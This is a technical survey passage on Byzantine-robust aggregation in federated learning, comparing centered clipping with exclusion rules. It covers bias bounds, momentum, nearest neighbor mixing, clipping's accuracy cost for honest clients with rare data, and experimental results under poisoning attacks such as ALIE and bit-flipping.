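Karimireddy and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind in 2021. Starting from a reference $v_0$, the result $v_l$ after $l$ clipping steps satisfies

$$\mathbb E\|v_l-\bar\Delta\|^2\ \le\ (9.7\,\delta)^l\cdot 3\,\mathbb E\|v_0-\bar\Delta\|^2+4000\,\delta\rho^2 ,$$

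where $\bar\Delta$ is the honest mean and $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The first term is what remains of the error in the starting reference. With 10% attackers, it shrinks by only 3% per step.

The second term is too large to be useful as a number. At 10% attackers it is $400\rho^2$, while an honest update picked at random would have an expected squared error of no more than about $\rho^2/2$. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to improve the constants. The result is useful because the remaining error is proportional to δ, so it disappears when there are no attackers. They also show that one step is enough if the starting reference is already within about ρ of the honest mean, which is why the method takes only one step by default.

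The theorem assumes at most 10% attackers and honest updates that are independent draws from the same distribution, so it does not cover non-IID data. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that does not need the second assumption and covers any share of attackers below one half.

#### Momentum

Even with identical data, honest gradients differ from round to round because each client computes them on a small random batch. Attackers can hide small shifts in this noise. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the current round's updates can be left with an error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves.

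The proof compares two training problems. In one, all clients are honest, and in each round a few of them send unusually large gradients that belong in the true average. In the other, attackers fake those gradients at the same rate. The two problems have different solutions, but there is a substantial probability that the server receives the same vectors in both, apart from their order.

Momentum removes this hiding place. Each client sends a running average of its gradients,

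$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i ,$$

which at β = 0.9 covers roughly its last ten. Independent noise largely cancels in such an average, but a shift that an attacker repeats in every round does not. The honest updates move closer together and the attacker's shift becomes visible. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared slope falls roughly as $\sqrt{\sigma^2(1/n+\delta)/T}$, so it goes to zero as training continues.

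This result holds only if the attackers are the same clients throughout. If a different set of clients could turn malicious in every round, the lower bound would apply to all methods. Momentum is probably less useful in a federation of phones, because the server selects each phone only occasionally and the phone's running average would be out of date.

More importantly for non-IID data, momentum averages out the noise within each client but not the differences between clients. In the convergence bound that Wang and colleagues use, the noise term shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the heterogeneity term, $36\kappa G^2$, does not.

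### The Huber loss and the truncated-quadratic loss

Wang and colleagues compare clipping with exclusion by writing both as the minimisation of a loss. The mean is the point $v$ that minimises the sum of squared distances to all updates. Under the Huber loss, the penalty for a distance $x$ is quadratic up to a threshold τ and then grows along a straight line:

$$\phi_{\text{Huber}}(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/2 & x\le\tau\\ \tau x-\tau^2/2 & x>\tau .\end{cases}$$

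The slope of the loss is the strength with which an update pulls the aggregate towards itself. It equals $x$ up to the threshold and τ beyond it. At the minimum, all these pulls cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_i-v\|}\right)=0 .$$

Centered clipping with a fixed radius settles at the point where the clipped differences between the updates and the aggregate add up to zero. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses this equation in a system without a trusted server, where peers check one another's aggregates by testing whether the sum is zero. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* shows that each clipping step is a step of gradient descent on the Huber loss, which is lowest at that point. The usual single step therefore stops before the minimum, unless the reference it started from was already there.

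Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, point out that the Huber loss gives the mean when the threshold is very large and the geometric median when it is very small. They also give clients with fewer examples a wider threshold, because a small dataset can produce a distant update by chance. This would help a small hospital but hurt the skin-image centre in Malkani's study, which had the most unusual updates and also the most data.

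The truncated-quadratic loss is the same up to the threshold and flat beyond it:

$$\phi_{\text{TQ}}(x)=\tfrac12\,\min\!\left(x^2,\ \tau^2\right).$$

A flat loss has no slope, so an update beyond the threshold has no pull. In each step the server adds up the differences of the updates within τ, ignores the others and divides by $n$. When it repeats the step until the result settles, it gets the mean of the updates it has kept. With a threshold of 2, the pulls are:

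| Distance of the update from the aggregate | Mean | Huber loss (centered clipping) | Truncated-quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

Statisticians make the same choice between winsorizing, which replaces extreme values with the nearest non-extreme value, and trimming, which removes them. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 100, winsorizing one value at each end gives 2, 2, 3, 7 and 7, with a mean of 4.2. Trimming leaves 2, 3 and 7, with a mean of 4. Centered clipping resembles winsorizing because it replaces a distant update with one in the same direction at distance τ. The truncated-quadratic rule resembles trimming.

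The analogy is inexact because winsorizing and trimming usually change a fixed number of values at each end, whereas a distance threshold may affect no updates in one round and many in the next. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) describes clipping and truncation with one formula, changing only the function applied to each difference from the reference, and gives both the same type of guarantee.

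### The bias that clipping leaves

Suppose that all honest updates lie within the threshold and all malicious ones beyond it. If clipping has settled at a distance $e$ from the honest mean, the $n-f$ honest updates pull it back with a total strength of $(n-f)e$. The attackers pull with a strength of at most $f\tau$, which they reach when all their updates lie in the same direction. The two forces balance at

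$$e=\frac{f\tau}{n-f}=\frac{\delta\,\tau}{1-\delta}.$$

The attackers keep this influence in every round, and Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting bias builds up during training.

For the threshold, Wang and colleagues use $\tau^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}(e^2+V)$. If the aggregate were exactly at the honest mean, this would be three times the typical honest distance $\sqrt V$ with 10% attackers, twice with 20% and 1.5 times with 30%. Substituting it into the balance gives their bias formula:

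$$e^2=\frac{\delta\,\Delta_m^2}{1-(1+\Delta_m^2)\,\delta}\;V .$$

The factor $\Delta_m$ measures how well the attackers coordinate. It is 1 if all their updates lie in the same direction from the aggregate and 0 if their pulls cancel. With 20% attackers, the squared error is $0.07V$ at $\Delta_m=0.5$ and $0.33V$ at $\Delta_m=1$. Attackers who can collude therefore have a strong incentive to choose the same direction, which reduces the formula to $e^2=\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}V$.

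The truncated-quadratic rule has no such bias in this situation. It ignores the attackers and settles at the honest mean.

The formula holds only if every honest update really is within the threshold. Let $G$ now be the distance of the farthest honest update from the honest mean. When the attackers all push the same way, the theorem's side condition becomes

$$\delta\le\frac{1}{2+\kappa_0},\qquad \kappa_0=\frac{G^2}{V}.$$

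Wang and colleagues print $\kappa_0$ as $G/\sqrt V$, without the square. But requiring $G+e\le\tau$, so that even the farthest honest update is within the threshold, leads to the squared ratio, which is stricter. The table gives the squared error and the limit on the farthest honest update:

| Attackers, all pushing the same way | Squared error of clipping | Largest allowed $G$, corrected condition | Largest allowed $G$, printed condition |
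|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.125\,V$ | $2.8\sqrt V$ | $8\sqrt V$ |
| 20% | $0.33\,V$ | $1.7\sqrt V$ | $3\sqrt V$ |
| 30% | $0.75\,V$ | $1.15\sqrt V$ | $1.33\sqrt V$ |

At 30%, the condition holds only if the honest clients' updates are all almost equally far from their mean. Above one third, it cannot hold, because the farthest update is never closer to the mean than the typical one.

The condition is hard to meet when one client is very different from the rest. If nine honest hospitals send the same update and a tenth sends a different one, $G^2/V$ is 9 and the largest permitted share of attackers is one in eleven, so the theorem covers at most one attacker alongside these ten hospitals. The formula may still be accurate with more attackers, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

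The five-update example satisfies the condition because its ratio $G^2/V$ is 2.65, below the limit of 3 for 20% attackers. With the threshold from the theorem, centered clipping settles 0.60 from the honest mean. The truncated-quadratic rule keeps D, drops E and returns the honest mean exactly.

### Why the worst-case guarantee does not separate the two rules

Despite this difference in bias, Wang and colleagues prove the same κ for both rules:

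$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}} .$$

The table compares it with the values that Allouah and colleagues proved for other rules.

| Rule | κ at 10% attackers | κ at 20% | κ at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Centered clipping and truncated-quadratic | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median and geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
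| Krum, counting one more neighbour than the original | 6.8 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

Bareilles and colleagues stress that a proved κ is only an upper limit on a rule's true worst case, and that a better proof could lower it. These figures therefore cannot be used to rank the rules. The κ for centered clipping is 8 to 19 times the bias in the previous table, so it is a poor guide to how the rule behaves against distant attackers who all push the same way.

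One real difference in the table is that, as attackers become rarer, κ falls towards zero for the trimmed mean and the two threshold rules but not for the medians or Krum. The earlier example with clients at −1 and +1 shows why. If 50 honest clients hold each value, a single attacker who sends +1 makes the median and Krum return +1, and the squared error equals the variance of the honest clients' values.

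To correct this, Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbor mixing (NNM). The server first replaces every update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies the median or another rule to these averages. NNM reduces κ to the order of $f/n$, which is the best possible order when attackers are well short of a majority.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) proves a better constant for clipping than for exclusion when training has no central server. Each device compares its neighbours' models with its own, which it can trust. If a device has $b$ malicious neighbours, dropping the $b$ largest differences has a proved constant of 4. Clipping all differences to the length of the $2b$-th largest has a constant of 2, and smaller is better. These constants are also upper limits, so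 they do not prove that clipping is the better rule. The paper also shows that clipping would reach the optimal constant of 1 if the device could set the threshold from its honest neighbours alone, so the gap between 2 and 1 comes from the choice of threshold rather than from clipping itself.

#### An honest client beyond the threshold

The bias formula covers only cases in which the distant updates are malicious. The five numbers from the lower bound also illustrate the case in which they are honest. In this table, the threshold is 0.4, and both rules start from the median and run until they settle.

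| Who sent the 1 | Honest mean | Truncated-quadratic result | Centered clipping result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Honest client with rare data (the attacker sent a 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |

Exclusion leaves no error in the first case, but in the second it discards the honest client's update entirely. Clipping leaves an error of 0.1 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. In the second case, where the outlier is honest, the squared error is a third of the honest variance for exclusion and 12% of it for clipping.

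If a rule excludes an honest minority as large as the group of attackers, and the attackers imitate the majority, the squared error in this example is $\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}V$. Clipping leaves the same squared error when the attackers it keeps all push in the same direction. Wrongly excluding honest clients can therefore cause as much error as wrongly keeping attackers, but the bias theorem accounts only for the error from kept attackers.

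(f, κ)-robustness itself favours exclusion in this example. When the honest updates are identical, their variance is zero, so even the small error of 0.1 breaks the guarantee for any κ. Returning 0.125, halfway between the two honest means, would minimise the larger of the two possible errors, but (f, κ)-robustness requires the server to return 0 and discard the rare data.

### Assumptions about the data and the threshold

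A value of κ limits the error only relative to the honest variance. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) makes explicit that once the differences between honest gradients are bounded, the same argument works for every (f, κ)-robust rule. Proofs usually bound these differences by assuming that the honest variance stays below a constant $G^2$ for every possible model.

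Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line by least squares. In their example, a model has one parameter θ and two honest clients hold one data point each. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the variance grow with the slope of the average honest loss:

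$$\text{honest variance}\ \le\ G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Under this weaker assumption, no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the share of attackers is below $1/(2+B^2)$. This limit equals the familiar one half only when $B=0$, and it falls to one third at $B=1$ and one sixth at $B=2$. A server cannot determine $B$ from the updates it receives, so the share of attackers it can tolerate is unknown.

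A rule can also do better than theory guarantees. Allouah and colleagues trained a least-squares model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three attackers. NNM with the trimmed mean succeeded against four standard attacks, even though the older assumption gives no guarantee in this setting.

A more practical problem is that the threshold in Wang and colleagues' theorems depends on the honest mean and the honest variance, which the server does not know. In the example with four zeros and a one, if the 1 is malicious, the honest variance is zero and both rules settle at 0. If the 1 is honest, the threshold is about 0.87 and both settle at 0.2. The same five updates can produce two different results only because the threshold depends on which of them are honest. The proved κ therefore applies to a server that has information no real server has.

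*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* contains a version of the Huber rule that adjusts its threshold step by step and has a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the honest variance. Wang and colleagues estimate the honest mean with the coordinate-wise median, and the variance by summing the squared median absolute deviation of each coordinate. In their tests on handwritten digits, the truncated-quadratic rule did about as well with these estimates as with the true values. Their method still needs an estimate of the number of attackers. Overestimating it increases κ, and underestimating it can make training diverge.

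A median-based variance estimate can also give too little weight to honest clients whose updates differ from the rest, the ones that matter most here. For the five updates, it puts the honest variance at 0.25 instead of 1.06, because the median absolute deviation reflects the similar updates A, B and C and largely ignores D. With the median as the starting point, this estimate gives a threshold of 1. The truncated-quadratic rule then excludes both D and E and ends up 0.56 from the honest mean, which it found exactly when given the true variance. One step of centered clipping with the same threshold and starting point leaves an error of 0.32.

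## Experiments without an attacker: the accuracy cost of clipping honest clients

Clipping can bias training even when every client is honest, because it shortens long updates and leaves short ones unchanged. Suppose two honest clients train a model with a single parameter $x$, and their losses are $\frac12(x+3)^2$ and $\frac12(x-1)^2$. At $x=0$ their gradients are +3 and −1. The mean is +1, so plain averaging would lower $x$ until it reached −1, which minimizes the clients' average loss. If the server clips each gradient to a magnitude of at most 1, the gradients become +1 and −1, which cancel, and the model stays at 0.

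The same thing happens anywhere between −2 and 0. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) repeats a similar example from Chen and colleagues (2020), in which the clients' own best values are 3 and −3. With a threshold of 1, training stops at any point between −2 and 2, although the joint optimum is 0.

With two clients, the model can stall on either side of the optimum, but when most clients agree, clipping biases it toward the majority. Suppose nine hospitals have data best fitted by $x=0$ and a tenth, with rare data, is best fitted by $x=10$. Each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its own best value. Plain averaging settles at $x=1$. If the server clips gradients at $c$, the nine hospitals each push the model toward 0 with a gradient of size $x$, while the tenth pushes it toward 10 with a gradient of size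 at most $c$, so the model settles at $x=c/9$. At $c=1$ this is 0.11, and the tenth hospital has lost almost nine tenths of its effect on the model. The bias disappears only when $c$ reaches 9. The same balance determined the attackers' bias under centered clipping, with the attackers in the place of the tenth hospital.

A median threshold does worse here. The threshold is the length of the nine similar gradients, which shrinks as the model approaches their optimum, so the tenth hospital's clipped gradient shrinks too. The model ends at 0, as if the tenth hospital had never taken part. Real updates contain noise from random batches, so their lengths shrink without reaching zero. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets each round's threshold to the median length from the round before, but never below a fixed minimum. In this example, the model would settle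 at a ninth of that minimum.

### When the bias disappears

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, analyse clipping in ordinary training on one machine. If the machine clips the exact gradient of the whole loss, only the length of the step changes, and training still reaches a point where the slope is zero. If it clips noisy gradients, some of them are long even at the optimum, and clipping can leave an average that points away from it. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and threshold $c$, the slope that remains is of the order of

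$$\min\!\left(\sigma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\right),$$

and no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Smaller steps reduce the ordinary noise but not this term.

In federated learning, the differences between clients act as the noise. If every client takes part and sends one exact gradient per round, $\sigma^2$ is the honest variance $V$, and using more data per client does not remove the bias. The proof of the lower bound uses a small minority of gradients, about 7%, that come from a loss with a distant optimum, while the rest come from another loss. A server could avoid the bias by clipping only the average of the updates, but then a single attacker could choose the average's direction.

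The bias vanishes if the threshold exceeds the length of every honest gradient near the optimum. Koloskova and colleagues note that one outlier in the data can make the necessary threshold very large. Some earlier proofs assume instead that the noise is symmetric. Symmetry ensures that the optimum is a resting point, but there may be others. In the two-client example, the gradients at the optimum are symmetric (+2 and −2), yet training can still stall elsewhere.

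Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, studied clients that take several training steps and then clip their own updates before sending them. Let $\alpha_i=\min(1,\,c/\|\Delta_i\|)$ be the fraction of client $i$'s update that survives clipping, $\tilde\alpha_i$ the fraction that would survive if its update contained no random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ the average of the $\tilde\alpha_i$. The main bias term in their convergence bound is proportional to

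$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(|\alpha_i-\tilde\alpha_i|+|\tilde\alpha_i-\bar\alpha|\Big).$$

The first difference comes from noise within a client and disappears if clients use all their data at every step, whereas the second comes from differences in update length between clients and remains even then. If all updates have the same length, clipping shrinks them by the same factor and the average keeps its direction, however much their directions differ. Clipping therefore puts clients with rare data at risk mainly because their updates tend to be long.

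The proof assumes that no gradient is longer than some constant. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) criticises this common assumption because it means a sufficiently high threshold never clips anything, which lets an analysis avoid the clipping bias. Without the assumption, clipped federated averaging generally fails to converge to the right point.

For a single round, *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives a limit that needs no such assumption. If $S$ is the group of honest clients and $S_c$ those whose updates exceed the threshold $C$, the squared bias is at most

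$$\frac{|S_c|}{|S|^2}\sum_{i\in S_c}(\|\Delta_i\|-C)^2 .$$

For the gradients +3 and −1 and a threshold of 1, this gives $\frac14\cdot 2^2=1$, which equals the squared gap between the true mean and the clipped mean. The paper also proves that the bias is at most a multiple of the honest variance, as long as at least one honest update stays unclipped. Setting the threshold at the median length ensures this whenever attackers are a minority. Without that condition the bound can fail. For example, identical updates of length 10 have zero variance, but a threshold of 1 shortens each of them to length 1.

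#### Clipping that makes training more accurate

Plain averaging is biased when clients take many local steps, and clipping can partly correct this bias. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three clients, whose losses are $\frac12(x-4)^2$, $\frac12(2x-1)^2$ and $\frac12(6x+1)^2$. The joint optimum is 0. With one local step per round, plain averaging reaches the optimum, while clipping at 1 ends at 0.5. If the clients instead train until they reach their own optima, plain averaging ends at 1.44 and clipping at 0.67. In that case, plain averaging gives the first client too much influence because its optimum is far away at 4, even though its loss is the least sensitive to $x$. Clipping reduces that influence.

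#### Error feedback

Later methods remove the bias by keeping track of what clipping cut off. In Clip21, each client keeps a memory vector, sends only the clipped difference between its new gradient and that memory, and then adds the clipped difference to the memory. If a client has a steady gradient of 3 and the threshold is 1, its memory grows from 1 to 2 to 3, so its full gradient counts after three rounds. Islamov and colleagues prove that this can fail when gradients are noisy, and they fix it by adding momentum on both the clients and the server. Their version converges however much the clients differ, without requiring a limit on gradient length. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the memory but replaces clipping with a smoothed form of normalisation.

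These methods were built for privacy, and they would weaken clipping as a defence, because clipping limits attackers only if what it removes is never restored. An attacker could build up its remembered contribution in the same way, by one threshold per round, to any size.

### The measured cost of fixed and median thresholds

Most experiments on clipping honest clients come from research on differential privacy, a guarantee that a trained model reveals very little about whether any one client took part. This guarantee requires clipping every update and adding random noise. Runs without the noise show how much clipping alone reduces accuracy.

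Zhang, Chen and colleagues set a fixed threshold at half the average update length, so that clipping affected many clients. The table gives the accuracy lost compared with plain averaging, in percentage points. AlexNet and ResNet-18 are image classifiers. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, and they used only the digits.

| Data | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits, IID | 0.19 | 0.02 |
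| EMNIST digits, two main classes per client | 3.60 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 examples per client | 4.83 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 examples per client | 7.30 | 1.55 |

The paper labels the last row non-IID, but each client in that row just has less data, with equal numbers of examples from all ten classes. Only the second row tests unequal class proportions. In that row, the accuracy loss ranged from noticeable to almost none, depending on the model. ResNet-18 lost less, and its updates were also closer to one another in length, as the theory would predict. The server used the same step size with and without clipping, so part of the loss may be due to slower training.

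Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, retuned the step size and found a much smaller cost. They also introduced a way to follow the median length without collecting the lengths themselves. Each client reports one bit, which tells the server whether its update was within the current threshold $C$. If $\bar b$ is the share of clients within it, the server sets

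$$C\leftarrow C\cdot\exp\!\big(-0.2\,(\bar b-0.5)\big).$$

The threshold falls when more than half the updates are within it and rises otherwise. If it starts far too low and clips every update, it takes about 25 rounds to grow tenfold. For privacy, the server adds noise to the count of bits as well.

The experiments covered six tasks with 100 clients per round. Without privacy noise, clipping improved results on three of them: classifying photographs into 100 classes, compressing images of handwriting, and predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts. Results were slightly worse on text by Shakespeare and on predicting tags for Stack Overflow posts. Clipping honest clients therefore need not lower average performance, provided the server compensates for the shorter steps.

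The main advantage of the median is that it avoids having to choose a fixed threshold for each task. Suitable fixed thresholds ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the six tasks, so a value from one task can be useless for another. With some privacy noise added, the median did about as well as the best of five fixed thresholds on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, tag prediction, it reached 51.5%, compared with 56.1% for a fixed threshold of 16, which clipped much harder.

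*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that a German next-word model for Google's keyboard, trained with median tuning, made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The privacy noise grows with the clipping threshold, so this result does not isolate the effect of clipping. The estimated median was still useful for choosing a fixed threshold.

### Clipping compared with medians and exclusion

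Karimireddy and colleagues also tested other rules in the digit experiment with 20 honest clients, where the coordinate-wise median learned only the most common digits. Centered clipping matched plain averaging at 98.8% accuracy, while the geometric median reached 82.6% and Krum 89.9%. When the same data were spread evenly over the clients, every rule reached at least 97.7%, so unequal data caused nearly all of the loss. The geometric median did worse than Krum even though it gives every update some weight and Krum discards all but one. Keeping every client is therefore not enough to preserve accuracy if the distant ones get too little weight. Centered clipping may have matched averaging partly because its radius was too large to clip much.

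Recent results without an attacker look quite different. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and on FEMNIST with 20. FEMNIST is a version of EMNIST in which each client holds one writer's characters. The paper applied nearest neighbor mixing (NNM) before every existing defence, so the figures for those defences include the effect of NNM. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three columns are for runs with ten local steps and no momentum.

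| Rule | Unequal digits, bare rules (Karimireddy and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, IID, after NNM (Ergisi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1, after NNM | FEMNIST, after NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging (without NNM) | 98.8 | 85.9 | 75.3 | 87.9 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 86.1 | 76.6 | 88.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 85.4 | 77.1 | 88.3 |
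| Trimmed mean | not tested | 85.8 | 77.0 | 88.1 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 85.8 | 74.1 | 88.2 |

After mixing, even the medians cause no measurable loss of accuracy. Several rules appear to beat plain averaging at α = 0.1, but differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The CIFAR-10 results don't include a spread over repeated runs, and plain averaging itself fell from 75.3% to 69.9% when the clients used momentum.

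PRODIGY, the paper's own rule, does not use mixing. It scores each client and gives zero weight to the lowest scorers. The number excluded equals the maximum possible number of attackers, which was three of the ten clients in the CIFAR-10 tests. At α = 0.1, PRODIGY reached 74.7% accuracy without momentum and 66.2% with it, 0.5 and 3.7 points below plain averaging, but it lost no accuracy on FEMNIST.

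Mixing may also remove rare information before the main rule is applied. Suppose four hospitals send (1, 0) and a fifth, with a rare disease, sends (0, 10), and the server allows for one attacker. After mixing, the four common updates are still (1, 0), while the fifth, averaged with three of them, becomes (0.75, 2.5). The average of the mixed updates is (0.95, 0.5), compared with (0.8, 2.0) for plain averaging. Mixing therefore removes three quarters of the rare contribution, and a coordinate-wise median of the mixed updates would remove the rest.

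### FedTether without attackers

Al-Masri claims that FedTether does not reduce accuracy when there are no attackers. The test used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, a Dirichlet α of 0.3 and five random seeds, and varied the number of attackers from zero to four. FedTether's accuracy almost exactly matched that of plain averaging at every number of attackers, including zero, but the text gives no accuracy figure for zero attackers. The figures it gives for the claim come from runs in which three of the ten clients carried out the stealthy ALIE attack. In those runs, FedTether reached 68.5% against 68.1% for plain averaging on CIFAR-10, 35.3% against 35.5% on CIFAR-100 and 98.1% against 98.7% on handwritten digits.

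The claim of no accuracy loss depends on every honest client staying inside the dead zone. With the paper's settings, a client always keeps its full weight if it is no more than about 1.6 times as far from the median update as the typical client. Beyond that, its weight depends on how much the other clients' distances from the median vary. A client twice as far away as the typical client keeps only 0.25% of its normal weight if the others are all about equally far from the median, but may keep all of it if their distances vary widely.

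Dirichlet splits are probably a favourable test because at α = 0.3 nearly every client has an unusual mix of classes, so no single one stands out much. A federation with nine similar hospitals and one specialist clinic would be much harder, and Al-Masri did not test one. The paper also doesn't report how often honest clients left the dead zone. Its results support a small average loss of accuracy in this setting, but not the general claim that there is no loss.

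### Who bears the cost

Many of these studies measured only average performance, including the clipping experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues and by Andrew and colleagues, the PRODIGY comparison, and FedTether. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn in *ByzFL* that robust rules can mistake honest outliers for attackers when data are very unequal, but the main score in their benchmarking software is also overall accuracy, measured under the most damaging attack.

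Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure on a minority of cases. If a rare disease makes up 2% of the test cases and the model stops recognising it, overall accuracy falls by at most two points, which is less than the variation of about five points between random seeds in FedTether's CIFAR-10 results under ALIE. Losing a whole class is easier to detect on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common in the test set and the loss can lower overall accuracy by up to ten points. But a client can be unusual in ways other than its labels, and even per-class accuracy would not reveal that the model had failed on such a client's data.

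Clipping honest clients probably lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. Koloskova and colleagues cite experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019), who found that under-represented classes have longer gradients, so clipping shortens them more. Those experiments clipped each example's gradient and added noise for privacy. In federated learning, the effect should be strongest when a few clients hold most of the examples of a class.

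*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers to report results by class and by group. In its method, the server uses a small set of labelled examples to test each client's model on every class, then gives more weight to clients that help with the classes the global model handles badly. The paper compares this method with plain averaging, norm clipping at the median length, Multi-Krum set to discard half the updates, and LFR, which discards the 40% of clients with the highest loss on the server's examples.

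In one test on CIFAR-10, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Accuracy on those two classes was close to zero under most methods, including plain averaging, so the test cannot measure how much clipping lowers it. The model learned the two classes only under FedVal and, to some extent, LFR. LFR excludes clients based on their loss on a set of examples that includes all ten classes. Clients with data from only eight classes have a higher loss on this set, so LFR tends to exclude the majority and keep the clients that have examples of the other two.

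More surprisingly, most of the robust rules treated the groups more equally than plain averaging did on FEMNIST. Each digit has about four times as many examples as each letter, and plain averaging recognised only 32% of lowercase letters, while FedVal reached 53%. Multi-Krum and LFR nevertheless ended with lower overall accuracy than the other methods on a test set with equal numbers from every class. The result probably differs from the CIFAR-10 test because many writers have some lowercase letters, so discarding or shortening one writer's update does not remove the only source of a class.

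Valadi and colleagues also predicted incomes from US census data split among 40 clients, and measured recall, the share of actual positive cases that the model finds. For an under-represented group, recall rose from 19% with plain averaging to 50% with FedVal. In this test, FedVal also scored clients on their recall for each group. The other robust rules improved on plain averaging in some cases but fell short of FedVal. Plain averaging can therefore work poorly for such groups too, and a defence that only matches its accuracy has the same problem.

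## Experiments with attacks meant to ruin accuracy

Wang and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like test of rescaling against exclusion. They compared centered clipping, in its Huber form, with their truncated-quadratic rule on the same data and gave both ten steps per round. The rules differ only in how they treat updates beyond the threshold, which clipping shortens and the truncated-quadratic rule ignores.

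Twenty clients trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues sorted part of the data by label, gave each client a consecutive block of it, and spread the rest evenly. When half the data was sorted, about 55% of a typical client's examples showed the same digit. The table gives accuracy in percent, with clipping first and the truncated-quadratic rule second.

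| Attack | 5 attackers, 50% sorted | 6 attackers, 50% sorted | 6 attackers, 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 95.9 / 95.0 | 95.1 / 93.4 | 94.0 / 92.1 |
| Mimic | 96.5 / 95.5 | 96.3 / 95.0 | 95.7 / 92.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 96.7 / 96.2 | 96.6 / 96.6 | 96.7 / 96.2 |
| Label-flipping | 97.2 / 96.3 | 96.5 / 96.6 | 91.2 / 96.5 |
| Inner product manipulation | 32.3 / 96.3 | 80.2 / 96.4 | 82.3 / 95.8 |
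| Bit-flipping | 9.8 / 95.8 | 9.8 / 95.4 | 9.8 / 93.8 |

Clipping gives higher accuracy than the truncated-quadratic rule under the two stealthy attacks, ALIE and Mimic. With five attackers the lead is about one point, not much more than the variation between runs. It grows to 2.8 points under ALIE with seven attackers, and to 3 points under Mimic when 70% of the data are sorted. Neither rule changes a malicious update within the threshold, so the lead probably comes from honest updates beyond it, which clipping keeps in part and the truncated-quadratic rule discards. The lead of one to three points therefore roughly measures how much those honest clients contribute to overall accuracy in this test.

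When clipping does worse, the gap is far larger. Under bit-flipping, it ended at exactly 9.82% accuracy in every run. That is the share of fours in the usual MNIST test set, so the model was probably labelling every image a four. Under label-flipping, clipping led by 0.9 points with five attackers but trailed by 9.9 points with seven.

The result for inner product manipulation with five attackers is unreliable, because the standard deviation is 47 points around a mean of 32%. One run that ended near 87% and two near 5% would produce these figures. Accuracy under clipping then rises to 81% with seven attackers, although the bias theorem predicts that more attackers should lower it. This may be partly because each attacker sends the honest mean reversed and multiplied by $3(n-f)/f$, which falls from 9 with five attackers to 5.6 with seven, so each update is shorter. But a clipped update has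 the same influence whatever its original length, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

#### Other rules in the same test

Both rescaling and exclusion rules can fail. With five attackers and half the data sorted, bit-flipping reduced accuracy to 12.6% with Krum, an exclusion rule, and to 21.6% with the geometric median, a rescaling rule. Accuracy was 93.6% with the coordinate-wise median and 91.6% with the trimmed mean.

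Under inner product manipulation, the geometric median reached 92.6% accuracy, 60 points more than clipping. Minimizing the Huber loss with a very small threshold gives the geometric median, so clipping probably fails under this attack partly because its threshold is too large.

Nearest neighbor mixing also helped the older rules under this attack. With half the data sorted, their accuracy without mixing fell once there were more than six attackers. With mixing, it stayed high even when nine of the 20 participants were attackers. The benefit disappeared when more than 80% of the data were sorted. Mixing then spreads the attack instead of diluting it, because an honest update's nearest neighbors more often include attackers' updates.

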